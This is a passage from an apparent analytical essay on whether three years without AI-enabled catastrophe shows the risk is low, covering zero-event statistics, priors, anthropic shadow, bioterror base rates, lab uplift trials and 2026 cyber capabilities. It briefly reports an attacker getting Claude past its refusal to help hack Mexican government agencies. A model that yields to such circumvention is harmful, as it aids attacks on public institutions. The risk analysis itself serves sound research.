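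For 167 patients the bound is 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk of 0.15%. The absence of reactions in this series therefore does not show that the new agent is even as safe as the old one. Bringing the bound down to 0.15% would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

Surgeons needed the same reminder a decade later, when many were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to them for n above 30. For shorter runs, the approximation of the logarithm is too inaccurate, and one has to solve the equation exactly.

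The AI record is such a short run if each year counts as one trial. With n = 3, the shortcut gives a useless bound of 100%. The exact calculation gives an upper bound of 63% on the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year. That corresponds to an average of about one catastrophe a year, which would still leave a 5% chance of none in three years. So three years without a catastrophe do not exclude even that rate. Excluding a yearly chance above 1% by this method would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

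Counting attempts instead of years gives a different bound. If people had made twelve independent attempts at a catastrophe and all had failed, the exact upper bound on the success rate would still be about 22% per attempt. This figure illustrates how little a dozen failures can rule out, but it doesn't apply to the twelve chatbot-assisted plots that the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism studied, because they were not a sample of attempts at catastrophe.

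A record's exposure is the amount of opportunity for an event that it covers, and it depends on the unit of counting. Most people who used AI in these three years were not trying to kill anyone, so their conversations are not relevant trials. The large number of users therefore does not by itself show that three years is a misleading measure of exposure.

Even a large number of failed attempts would not lower the bound on catastrophes per year. Suppose there had been 1,000 serious attempts a year for three years, and all had failed. The rule of three would bound the chance of success at 3 in 3,000, or 0.1% per attempt. At 1,000 attempts a year, that still allows an average of one catastrophe a year, the same as before, because counting attempts only divides the same three years into smaller pieces. The failures would tell us something about how hard an attack is, which would be useful if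 the number of attempts changed.

#### What the bound does not mean

The 63% figure is an upper bound on the risk of catastrophic misuse, not an estimate of it. If the risk were that high, a clean record would start to look surprising. Lower values fit the record better, and zero fits best, but zero is not a sound estimate either, because three years without an event do not show that the event is impossible.

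Winkler and colleagues became interested in this problem when Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, tested positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders. The roughly 13,000 babies tested before her had all correctly tested negative, but the disorder affects only about one baby in 250,000, so it was unclear how worried the family should be.

Casey's chance of having the disorder depends on how often the test gives a false alarm, and no false alarm had yet occurred. If the true rate was zero, she certainly had the disorder. If it was 3 in 13,000, the upper bound from the rule of three, her chance was a little under 2%. The researchers combined the 13,000 results with what medical experts knew about the test and arrived at about 5%. The "cautious" figure for false alarms had made the danger to the child look almost three times smaller than it was. They recommend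 being candid rather than conservative, which means stating everything one believes about a risk instead of assuming a worst case and hoping that it errs on the safe side.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also points out that worst-case estimates become more pessimistic when analysts combine them. Suppose an attacker must get past two independent barriers, and nobody has passed either in 30 recorded tries at each. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 10% on the chance of passing each barrier, and multiplying the two gives 1%. For the true chance to be that high, both barriers would have to be about as weak as their bounds allow, or one would have to be weaker still, so the 1% is more pessimistic than the label "95%" suggests. An analyst who builds a long attack scenario out of such bounds can exaggerate the risk considerably without making an error at any single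 step.

### How the starting view dominates

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the chance that an event will happen on the next trial after it has happened s times in n trials. If every probability between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely at the start, that chance is (s + 1)/(n + 2). After three years without a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe in the fourth year is therefore 1/5, or 20%.

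The 20% figure comes mostly from the starting assumption. Laplace's rule treats every probability as equally likely before there is any data, which amounts to assuming that a catastrophe next year is as likely as not. Hardly anyone believes that about any kind of catastrophe. Three years without one lowered the estimate from 50% to 20%, but a different starting assumption would have produced a different estimate.

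Statisticians call a starting view a prior. A convenient way to express one is as imaginary experience, as if the person had already watched some number of years and seen some number of catastrophes in them. The person then adds real years to the imaginary ones. Laplace's rule is equivalent to starting with one catastrophe in two imaginary years.

| Starting view, as imaginary experience | Chance in the next year, before any data | Chance in the next year, after three clean years |
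|---|---|---|
| One catastrophe in 2 years (Laplace) | 50% | 20% |
| Half a catastrophe in 1 year | 50% | 12.5% |
| One catastrophe in 10 years | 10% | 7.7% |
| One catastrophe in 100 years | 1% | 0.97% |

Three more years without a catastrophe barely change an estimate that already has the equivalent of a century's experience behind it. They change an estimate a lot if it started with very little evidence, but that mainly shows the first guess was poor.

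The estimate from Laplace's rule also depends on when the count starts. If the record begins with GPT-2 in 2019, there have been about seven years without a catastrophe, and the estimated chance of one in the next year is 1 in 9. If only models as capable as Mythos are relevant, the record is less than a year old and the estimate is still close to one half. The right starting point depends on which models could have helped someone cause a catastrophe, and the rule can't be used to determine that.

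Winkler and colleagues show that using a neutral prior does not avoid the problem. Statisticians use several priors that are supposed to represent ignorance, and these give nearly the same result when there is plenty of data but can give very different results when there are zero events. After ten trials with no events, the upper 95% limit can be anywhere from almost zero to 24%, depending on the prior. After 20 such trials, the top of that range is still 13%.

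An informed prior can change the answer even more. Before seeing the 167 patients, a doctor might expect the new contrast agent to be about as risky as the old one, and be 95% sure it was no more than five times as risky. With that prior, zero events in 167 patients gives an upper limit of 0.11%, about a sixteenth of what the rule of three allows. The difference comes entirely from what the doctor already knew about contrast agents.

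The same applies to AI misuse. If one person says after three years without a catastrophe that the yearly risk is 0.1%, and another says it is 5%, neither can have got that figure from the record. Their figures must come from beliefs about how many people want to cause a catastrophe, how hard it is and how much AI helps. Those beliefs may be well founded, but they need separate evidence.

### The limits of failure-free operation

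The problem is especially hard for engineers when they need to show that a failure is extremely rare before anyone uses the product. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that testing could not show this for the software in aircraft, trains and nuclear plants.

The best-known requirement is for civil airliners, which must have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure.

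Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer knows nothing else about it. Littlewood and Strigini represent that ignorance with a prior much like Laplace's and find that the chance of a further t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). A perfect run of any length therefore gives only even odds of another run as long. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, an engineer would first have to watch the program run for a billion hours without failing, or about 114,000 years.

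For a clean record of three years, the formula gives a 50% chance of three more clean years, a 23% chance of ten more and a 9% chance of thirty more. These figures show how little someone would know from the record alone, and are not forecasts of AI catastrophe.

The engineer can make up the difference with confidence in the program's design, but that confidence must be almost as high before the test as after it. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a tester who has time for only 1,000 hours of testing and wants to conclude that the program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. One set of prior beliefs that leads to this conclusion already gave the program a 46% chance before the test, so 1,000 hours without a failure raised the tester's confidence only from 46% to 50%. With other priors that would work, the test also adds little, and in some cases even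 less.

The difficulty depends on how far a conclusion goes beyond the record, whatever the units, so it applies to AI even though nobody asks AI for a billion safe hours. Someone who concludes from three years without a catastrophe that catastrophic misuse happens less than once in 1,000 years is extrapolating by a factor of more than 300. The tester was extrapolating from 1,000 hours by a factor of 1,000. The three-year record gives much better support to the weaker claim that a catastrophe does not happen every few months.

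Watching and repairing a system for longer also brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give test data for a military-style command and control program whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total running time rose almost twelvefold. Returns diminish because the faults that cause frequent failures are found and repaired early, leaving those that rarely cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

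Misuse may follow a similar pattern. Fraud and data theft with AI happen often, so defenders see them and can respond. An attack method that would succeed once in several decades would probably not have succeeded yet, so defenders would have had no failure to learn from. The absence of a catastrophe so far is therefore good evidence that no easy and popular route to one exists, but poor evidence about difficult and unpopular routes.

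A safety record also describes a particular version of a system in particular conditions. An operating system that is reliable at one site may crash constantly at another, and repairing one fault can introduce a worse one. After each change, engineers need new evidence to restore part of their confidence. Developers replace AI models much faster than airlines replace flight software, and newer models can do things the older ones could not. Most of the years without a catastrophe therefore come from models that a serious attacker would no longer choose.

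Engineers can sometimes prove that a complex product is very reliable by watching a great many copies at once. Telephone switches in the American Bell system reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage on 15 January 1990. When direct observation isn't enough, engineers can add other evidence, such as the past success of the same design methods. Littlewood and Strigini think this helps, but not dramatically. They also describe a more practical response, which is to avoid making safety depend on a claim nobody can check. Under British guidance for nuclear plants at the time, nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record, so the plants needed separate backup protection.

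### Disasters that leave nobody to count them

Another, more philosophical worry is that people can only look back on a history they survived. If a disaster would have killed everyone, anyone who examines the record will find it clean, however dangerous the world is.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people underestimate some natural risks because they can only look back on a history that humans survived. Their example is a volcanic eruption as large as Toba's in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, which may have reduced humanity to around 1,000 people. Suppose that the chance of such an eruption in a million years is 50%, and that humans have a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 100 such worlds, 50 have no eruption, and humans survive in 5 of the other 50. That leaves 55 worlds with people in them, only 5 of which have had an eruption. Survivors who went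 by their own history would put the chance of an eruption at about 9%, when it is really 50%.

The error in this model grows as the disaster gets deadlier. The three researchers conclude that we should have "no confidence" in history-based estimates of the risk of an event that nobody could survive. They apply this to a 1983 argument by the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees, who reasoned that particle accelerators would not destroy the Earth because cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and the Moon with greater energy for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues object that even if such collisions could destroy the Earth, observers would exist only where the Earth had survived.

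Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this reasoning leaves out half of the evidence. Survivors in a dangerous world would find misleadingly few eruptions in their past, but such a world is very unlikely to have long-term survivors. In the volcano example, humanity has a 55% chance of surviving any one period, so its chance of surviving 20 is about 1 in 156,000. If the true chance of an eruption were 1 in 11, its chance of surviving 20 periods would be about 18%. Surviving that long is therefore strong evidence that eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that this evidence exactly offsets the bias, so the observed frequency is a fair guide to the true one.

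Thomas imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history from a safe distance. The Martian would have existed whatever happened on Earth, so no anthropic shadow limits what she can observe. She should take the Earth's long survival as a sign that fatal eruptions are rare. A human with the same geological facts has the same evidence about eruptions and should draw the same conclusion. An earlier forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, makes a related point using a planet where past catastrophes affect the colour of the sky but not anyone's survival. Once the inhabitants know their own history, they learn nothing more about the risk from the colour of the sky.

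Thomas's argument seems stronger to me, but the dispute is not settled. The argument assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. Thomas acknowledges that philosophers disagree about that assumption.

The clean-record argument does not depend on settling this dispute, because catastrophic misuse, as defined here, would leave most people alive. If an attack killed a million people out of eight billion, about 99.99% of those who might have examined the record would survive. If we use that share as the chance of survival in the formula of Ćirković and colleagues, and assume a 50% chance of an attack, the error is less than a hundredth of one percent. Even an attack that killed a tenth of humanity would lead us to underestimate the risk by only about 6%. The effect could be large for human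 extinction, but only if Thomas is wrong.

Ordinary selection could weaken the evidence more. Thomas describes a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher chose people who were still alive. If the researcher had chosen ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, the result would be impressive. A sceptic who searched a list of feared technologies and picked one because nothing had gone wrong with it would make the same mistake as the researcher. The AI record does not have this flaw, because people singled out AI misuse as a danger before the years without a catastrophe began. Those years are therefore evidence, though three years is not much.

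## How rare such attacks were before AI

According to premise 2, a high risk would probably have produced a catastrophe by now. To test this, we need to know how often such attacks happened before AI (the base rate) and estimate how much AI has raised that rate. For biological attacks, though not for cyberattacks, the base rate is so low that even a large rise would leave the expected number of catastrophes close to zero.

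### The historical count

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, spent heavily on weapons of mass destruction but killed fairly few people with them. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research institute GovAI, puts the cult's wealth at $500 million to $2 billion, adjusted for inflation, and its spending on these weapons at about $60 million. Its attempts to make biological weapons, including anthrax, failed, and it turned to sarin, a nerve agent. In March 1995 the cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and severely injuring 50. Transformer reports that the attack could have killed hundreds, perhaps thousands, if the cult had released the sarin as first planned. Al-Qaeda spent about $900,000, also adjusted for inflation, on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people.

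The anthrax letters followed a few weeks after those attacks and killed five people. The FBI's suspect was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher. Second Thoughts counts the letters as the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s. Its other examples, which killed nobody, are a Salmonella attack meant to sway a local election, a release of crop pests in California, and two attempts to send ricin, a poison, by post.

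Looser definitions give larger counts. Steph Batalis, a biosecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there had been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. Righetti cites a study that found 14 cases of terrorists interested in biological weapons in the twentieth century, eight of whom acquired one. Righetti also cites a database of 130 attempts to obtain biological weapons, 26 of them successful, but then uses the same database to count only 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024. Righetti does not explain why the two figures differ so much.

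All these counts leave out attempts that never became public. About eight ricin incidents have become public in the United States this century, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year in the country probably intend to use it. Epidemics would be much harder to miss, and as far as anyone knows, no terrorist has ever started one.

### What a tenfold rise would predict

Righetti estimates that, without help from AI, the chance of a lone attacker starting an epidemic is about 0.15% a year, or 0.0045 expected epidemics over three years. If AI had made such attacks ten times as likely throughout that period, the expected number would be 0.045. The chance of seeing none would still be about 96%, so even someone who believed in a tenfold rise should have expected no such epidemics.

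The result depends heavily on the reference class, which is the set of past events that we treat as comparable.

| Event | Rate before AI | Expected in three years | Expected at ten times the rate | Chance of none at ten times the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic started by a lone attacker | 0.15% a year (Righetti's model) | 0.0045 | 0.045 | 96% |
| Fatal bioterrorist attack | 1 in about 40 years | 0.075 | 0.75 | 47% |
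| Known pursuit of a biological agent | 13 in 32 years | 1.2 | 12 | below 0.001% |

If fatal bioterrorist attacks had become ten times as frequent, the chance of at least one by now would have been slightly better than even. The absence of any is mild evidence against such a rise, but an attack like the anthrax letters would not be a catastrophe. Aum's attack comes closer, because its 64 dead and severely injured would exceed the threshold of 50 in the Californian and New York laws. If it was the only chemical or biological attack of that size in 40 years, the figures for such attacks are the same as for fatal bioterrorist attacks.

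A single event is also too little data to estimate a rate precisely. With one attack in 40 years, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one every 1,600 years to one every seven years.

A dozen publicly known attempts in three years would be a striking change, so the last row seems to offer a much stronger test, but only of whether AI made more people try. If AI mainly helped people who would have tried anyway, attempts would stay flat while successes increased, and successes are too rare to show a change this quickly.

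### Why so few people have tried

Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience and wrote up their explanations in Second Thoughts. Besides the problems of timing and aim, they point out that biological weapons are hard to make, and that a state would have to vaccinate its own people to protect them from a virus, which is hard to do secretly.

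AI may not change attackers' preference for bombs and guns. Olvera accepts that AI can make some of the biology easier and help with planning and buying supplies. But it also helps people plan bombings, chemical attacks and cyberattacks, so biological weapons could become easier to make without becoming more attractive. Olvera lists developments that might undermine this reasoning, such as laboratory robots that reduce the need for skill, or economic upheaval that leaves more people with a grievance.

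Terrorists also have reasons to avoid contagious diseases. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which does not spread from person to person and so is less likely to kill the group's own supporters. A lone attacker may have fewer people to protect. Some of the experts said that Aum and Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been available to them.

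The difficulty of the work probably discourages people too. Righetti estimates that of the would-be attackers willing to spend a month on a biological weapon, about a third would keep going for three months and only 8% for a year. If the work were easier, there might therefore be more attacks even if the number of would-be attackers stayed the same.

### How many people have the ability

Two experts gave Olvera very different estimates of how many Americans have the skill and resources to misuse a virus's genetic code. Matt Sharkey of RAND, a research organisation, started with about 100,000 academic biologists and doctoral students. After allowing for skills, equipment and the ability to work out the method from published papers, Sharkey reduced this to 6,000 to 10,000. Including people at private companies could multiply that by 1.5 to 3, to as many as 30,000.

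Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, started with a larger group of 400,000 to 700,000 people and narrowed it to 40 to 70 by assuming that one person in ten has the knowledge for the hardest step, one laboratory in ten has the right equipment, and one person in a hundred could work unsupervised and unnoticed for long enough. The two experts disagreed mainly about how difficult the hardest step is and whether anyone would notice a colleague using the laboratory at night.

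Montague's figure is probably too low because multiplying the three fractions assumes that they are independent. Someone who knows how to do the hardest step is more likely than other biologists to work in a laboratory equipped for it. Sharkey could still be too optimistic about how many people would succeed.

The historical record cannot settle the dispute. Righetti's central guess is that in any year about 0.3 in every million capable biology PhDs would try to cause an epidemic. At that rate, 30,000 capable people would produce one attempt in about 110 years and 50 would produce one in about 67,000 years, so in either case we should expect to have seen none.

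### Motive, practical skill or knowledge

If attacks were rare mainly because few people wanted to commit them, or because they required practical skill that can be learned only in a laboratory, then AI changes little and their past rarity is reassuring. But if the main limit was knowledge, Amodei's worry applies, because the old rate comes from a time when most people who wanted to attack did not know how.

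Aum's history fits more than one of these explanations. The cult had the motive and plenty of money, so something else must have stopped its biological programme. A sceptic might say the cult lacked practical skill, which a chatbot could not have supplied. Someone more worried might reply that it needed a patient expert adviser, including for the release of the sarin. Batalis points out that there have been too few biological attacks to tell easily whether knowledge is the barrier.

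Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) made the sceptical case in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, when the evidence was mostly about planning. They argued that information is only an early step, and that an attacker must still obtain materials, make the agent and release it. The studies comparing chatbots with the internet had found no significant advantage for chatbots, but Peppin and colleagues noted that these were small and did not rule out a different result with better models.

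By early 2025 there was little doubt about the models' knowledge. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recounts that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was still unclear whether a beginner could use that knowledge to do laboratory work.

#### The Active Site trial

The Active Site trial, the largest test of whether AI helps beginners with biology tasks, found that mid-2025 models gave them no significant help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with or without AI and gave them eight weeks for tasks similar to those involved in producing a virus. The models' safety filters were off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

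These numbers are too small to show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. The trial is good evidence against a fivefold or tenfold effect on such tasks with mid-2025 models, but it can't exclude a doubling.

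One likely reason was that beginners lacked practical skill. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, found that bad advice was also partly to blame. They reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, which began with choices that participants could make at a computer. In the AI group, 56 people were originally coded as having made the first choice correctly, but only 12 completed the task. The notebooks showed that just 29 had used a combination that could have worked. Of those 29, as many as 41% succeeded at the practical part.

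Some of the others might have failed at the lab work even with better advice, so 41% is probably too high. But newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues identified, so the trial's result may understate the risk from current models.

#### Other evidence on skill and knowledge

AI helps beginners much more with tasks that involve no hands-on work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as beginners with only the internet. On three of the four tests with an expert comparison, beginners with AI also did better than experts who had only the internet. The AI models often scored higher on their own than the beginners did using them, so the beginners were not getting full use of the models.

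The protection offered by the practical barrier depends on which skills an attacker needs. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that people wrongly lump together two kinds of skill: basic techniques, which beginners can learn in days or weeks, and the judgement to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basics. The Active Site trial partly supports them. Growing cells was thought to depend heavily on hands-on training, but 55% of the people without AI managed it. However, very few completed the whole sequence, and participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

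Later research has not settled whether AI helps people with laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two other controlled laboratory trials, with eight and ten participants. One found no evidence that AI helped, and the other found a trend suggesting that it did but was too small to be conclusive. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, calls the laboratory evidence mixed, but cites work showing that current models can accurately guide a user through recreating live poliovirus.

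In November, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a trial in which beginners had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, using either the company's new model or a Chinese rival, Kimi K3. The trial was too small for a statistically significant result, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. As of early December 2026, no trial as large as Active Site's seems to have reported results for models released this year.

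Even if a laboratory trial clearly showed that AI helps beginners, attacks would not necessarily follow, because such trials measure ability and most people who gain the ability will never want to use it for an attack. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a repeat of the Active Site trial in which AI made beginners five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

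### From ability to annual risk

Righetti's report tries to combine motive, skill and knowledge in one estimate. It covers only lone attackers, meaning up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, so it excludes groups like Aum. It defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

Righetti starts with everyone who has a given level of education and enough money, then estimates what share would get past each obstacle. The table gives the central estimates. Where AI changes a figure, the second number applies if future models pass two tests of their ability to help.

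| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Other science and engineering graduates | Everyone else with enough money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20%, rising to 40% | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.1%, rising to 1% |
| Would also overcome the practical obstacles outside it | about 65% | about 26% | about 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |

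Multiplying down each column and adding the results gives about 0.008 attacks a year without AI. Righetti thinks one attack in five would become an epidemic, which makes the annual chance of an epidemic about 0.16%. With AI, the same calculation gives about 0.056 attacks a year and a 1.1% chance of an epidemic. Righetti's simulations, which allow for uncertainty in every figure, give a 0.15% chance without AI and 1.0% with it.

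The number of capable people rises about elevenfold in those simulations, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold, because Righetti expects the newly capable people to be less inclined to try. On the central estimates, biology PhDs account for about three quarters of the attacks without AI and about a fifth with it. The record from before AI mostly reflects what biology PhDs chose to do, so it is little evidence of what the other capable people would do.

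The estimate of how many people would try is the weakest part of the model. Past cases of terrorists seeking unconventional weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates. Publicly known plots to kill US presidents suggest a rate about ten times as high, assuming people attempt the two crimes equally often. Righetti chose 0.03, while some of the experts surveyed gave answers as high as 100. The final estimates therefore range widely, from 0.02% to 1.4% a year without AI and from 0.15% to 13% with it. Six experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the report gave somewhat lower central estimates of 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it.

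The rise to 1.0% also depends on two conditions. A trial would have to find that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to produce an influenza virus within three months, and AI would have to help them write attack plans that a panel of judges considers satisfactory. The mid-2025 AI models came nowhere near meeting the first condition in the Active Site trial. So for most of the record so far, the model's prediction is the old rate of 0.15%, before accounting for safeguards.

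Three years without such an attack hardly distinguish an annual chance of 0.15% from one of 1.0%, but they are modest evidence against 13%, the top of the range. If the chance had been 13% in each year, the probability of seeing no attack in three years would have been about 66%.

### Cyber disasters

Cyber disasters have been more common. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software, wiping computers at banks and ministries, then at shipping and drug companies around the world. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, and the White House put the damage at more than $10 billion, ten times the legal threshold for a catastrophe. Six weeks earlier, another self-spreading program, WannaCry, had disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England.

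If only NotPetya counts as a disaster of national scale, the rate over the 25 years before the AI record began was 4% a year. After a tenfold rise, we would expect 1.2 disasters in three years, with a 30% chance of none. If WannaCry counts too, we would expect 2.4, with a 9% chance of none. Two events are a weak basis for a rate, particularly as both programs exploited the same leaked American hacking tool. Even so, the absence of disasters over those three years counts heavily against a tenfold rise in cyber disasters and hardly at all against a tenfold rise in engineered epidemics.

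Because ordinary cyberattacks are so common, the absence of a disaster is even more informative. Batalis notes that cyber risk researchers, unlike biologists, have a huge sample of successful and failed attacks to study. They can see how often attackers get into a network, what they do next and where defenders stop them. If AI had made it easy to turn a break-in into a national disaster, some of the hundreds of known AI-assisted attacks might have come close. In biology, an absence of attacks could mean that nobody tried, that everyone failed or that someone is still preparing one.

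Most hackers want money or secrets, so their attacks are not failed attempts at a disaster. Some are still relevant, because self-spreading malware can cause more harm than its makers intend, and NotPetya did much of its damage far beyond Ukraine. The timing of the tenfold rise matters more, because models able to carry out much of an attack themselves became common only in 2026. If the rise began six months ago, we would expect 0.2 disasters since then based on the NotPetya rate, and the chance of seeing none would be about 82%.

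## The delay between a capability and its use in attacks

Whether we should have seen a disaster by now depends on when AI began to make one more likely. This can happen well after a developer first builds a dangerous model, because the model has to reach people who want to misuse it, and they need time to plan. Even if the models of late 2026 carry a high risk, they could not have caused an attack in 2024. Premise 2, that a high risk would probably have produced a catastrophe already, therefore holds only if attackers have had enough time.

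### From a restricted model to an attack

A dangerous capability tends to appear first in a model that few people can use. Other developers then match it and sell access to the public, and later an open-weight model catches up. Threat actors still have to notice how the model could help them, build it into a plan and carry the plan out. Most have to wait for each stage, though some may skip one, perhaps by stealing access to a restricted model.

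Researchers have measured how long hacking ability takes to spread to open-weight models. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute compared the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 with older closed models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four months on short hacking tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap for the newer GLM-5.3 at six to seven months. There is less evidence on biology, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 was also only a few months behind.

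The later stages are much faster in cyber than in biology. Attackers start scanning for a software flaw within minutes of its announcement, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Planning can be nearly as quick. In 2025 and 2026 one person used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Claude at first refused to help scout the targets, but 40 minutes later the attacker had got round the refusal and begun the live attack.

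An attack that caused a national disaster would take longer to prepare than a break-in. The attacker would have to get into many organisations, or into a few particular ones, and learn how their equipment works. An attacker who wanted to do the most damage might also wait for a war or a cold winter.

In biology, AI can speed up reading and planning, but it can't make cells grow faster. Nearly all the beginners in the Active Site trial failed to finish within eight weeks, and a real attacker would also need time to find a laboratory and buy materials without attracting attention. Each failed batch could add weeks. Aum Shinrikyo worked on biological and chemical weapons for about five years before its attack on the Tokyo subway. Someone who began a plot with a model released in early 2026 could easily still be preparing.

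| Stage | Cyberattack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| The capability reaches open-weight models | About 4 to 7 months | A few months, on thin evidence |
| Attackers notice it | Minutes to weeks | Unknown |
| Attackers prepare | Hours for a simple break-in, probably months for a national disaster | Months to years |
| The attack takes effect | Minutes to days | Days to weeks |

### Two worms

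Software worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, provide well-dated examples of delay. On 24 July 2002 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in its database software, and within days a researcher had demonstrated how to exploit it. The SQL Slammer worm, which used the flaw, appeared on 25 January 2003, six months after the patch. According to *Machine Speed is a lie*, an essay by the security researcher Marcus Hutchins (MalwareTech), the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable machine in under ten minutes. Healey (2026) recalls in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* that the investment bank where he worked cut off its internet access for a week.

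Someone who looked at the flaw on New Year's Day 2003, 24 days before the worm appeared, would have seen five months without an attack, even though the method was public and many machines were unpatched.

The delay before WannaCry was shorter. Microsoft patched the flaw on 14 March 2017. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a hacking tool that exploited the flaw, and WannaCry struck on 12 May, 28 days after the leak. The US National Security Agency had reportedly used the tool in secret for more than five years, and in that time it caused no public disaster. The disaster came only after the leak made the tool available to criminals and foreign states.

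These cases are famous because the attacks happened. Thousands of other flaws never led to a worm. So the two examples show that a dangerous capability can go unused for months before a disaster, but not that a disaster usually follows.

In *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, identified 495 for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 23% of them on or before the day they were published, but about 30% only after more than a year. The median delay was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

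Healey describes a much steeper fall in the delay, from ten months to three hours in five years. The two figures can't both describe the typical flaw. VulnCheck's figure is the better guide to the usual delay because it covers every exploited flaw the company knew of, though three hours is plausible for the flaws attackers want most. Healey also reports that organisations take 243 days on average to install a patch, so an attacker who waits 80 days will still find many unpatched targets.

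All these delays are between the publication of a flaw and ordinary attacks. The delay between a new AI capability and a catastrophe is probably longer, because the attacker has more to learn and prepare.

### The capabilities of 2026

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It was also the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, though it succeeded in only three of ten attempts. On 30 April, AISI reported that a rival model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had solved 71.4% of its hardest hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos, according to Digital Today.

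Capabilities then advanced quickly. In early September, OpenAI limited the release of its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) reports that under the right conditions the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws without human oversight. In one internal test, it discovered two such flaws and used them as steps in an attack.

On 1 December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. It had much stronger security than the network Mythos broke into, and nobody had deliberately left a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168.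 OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

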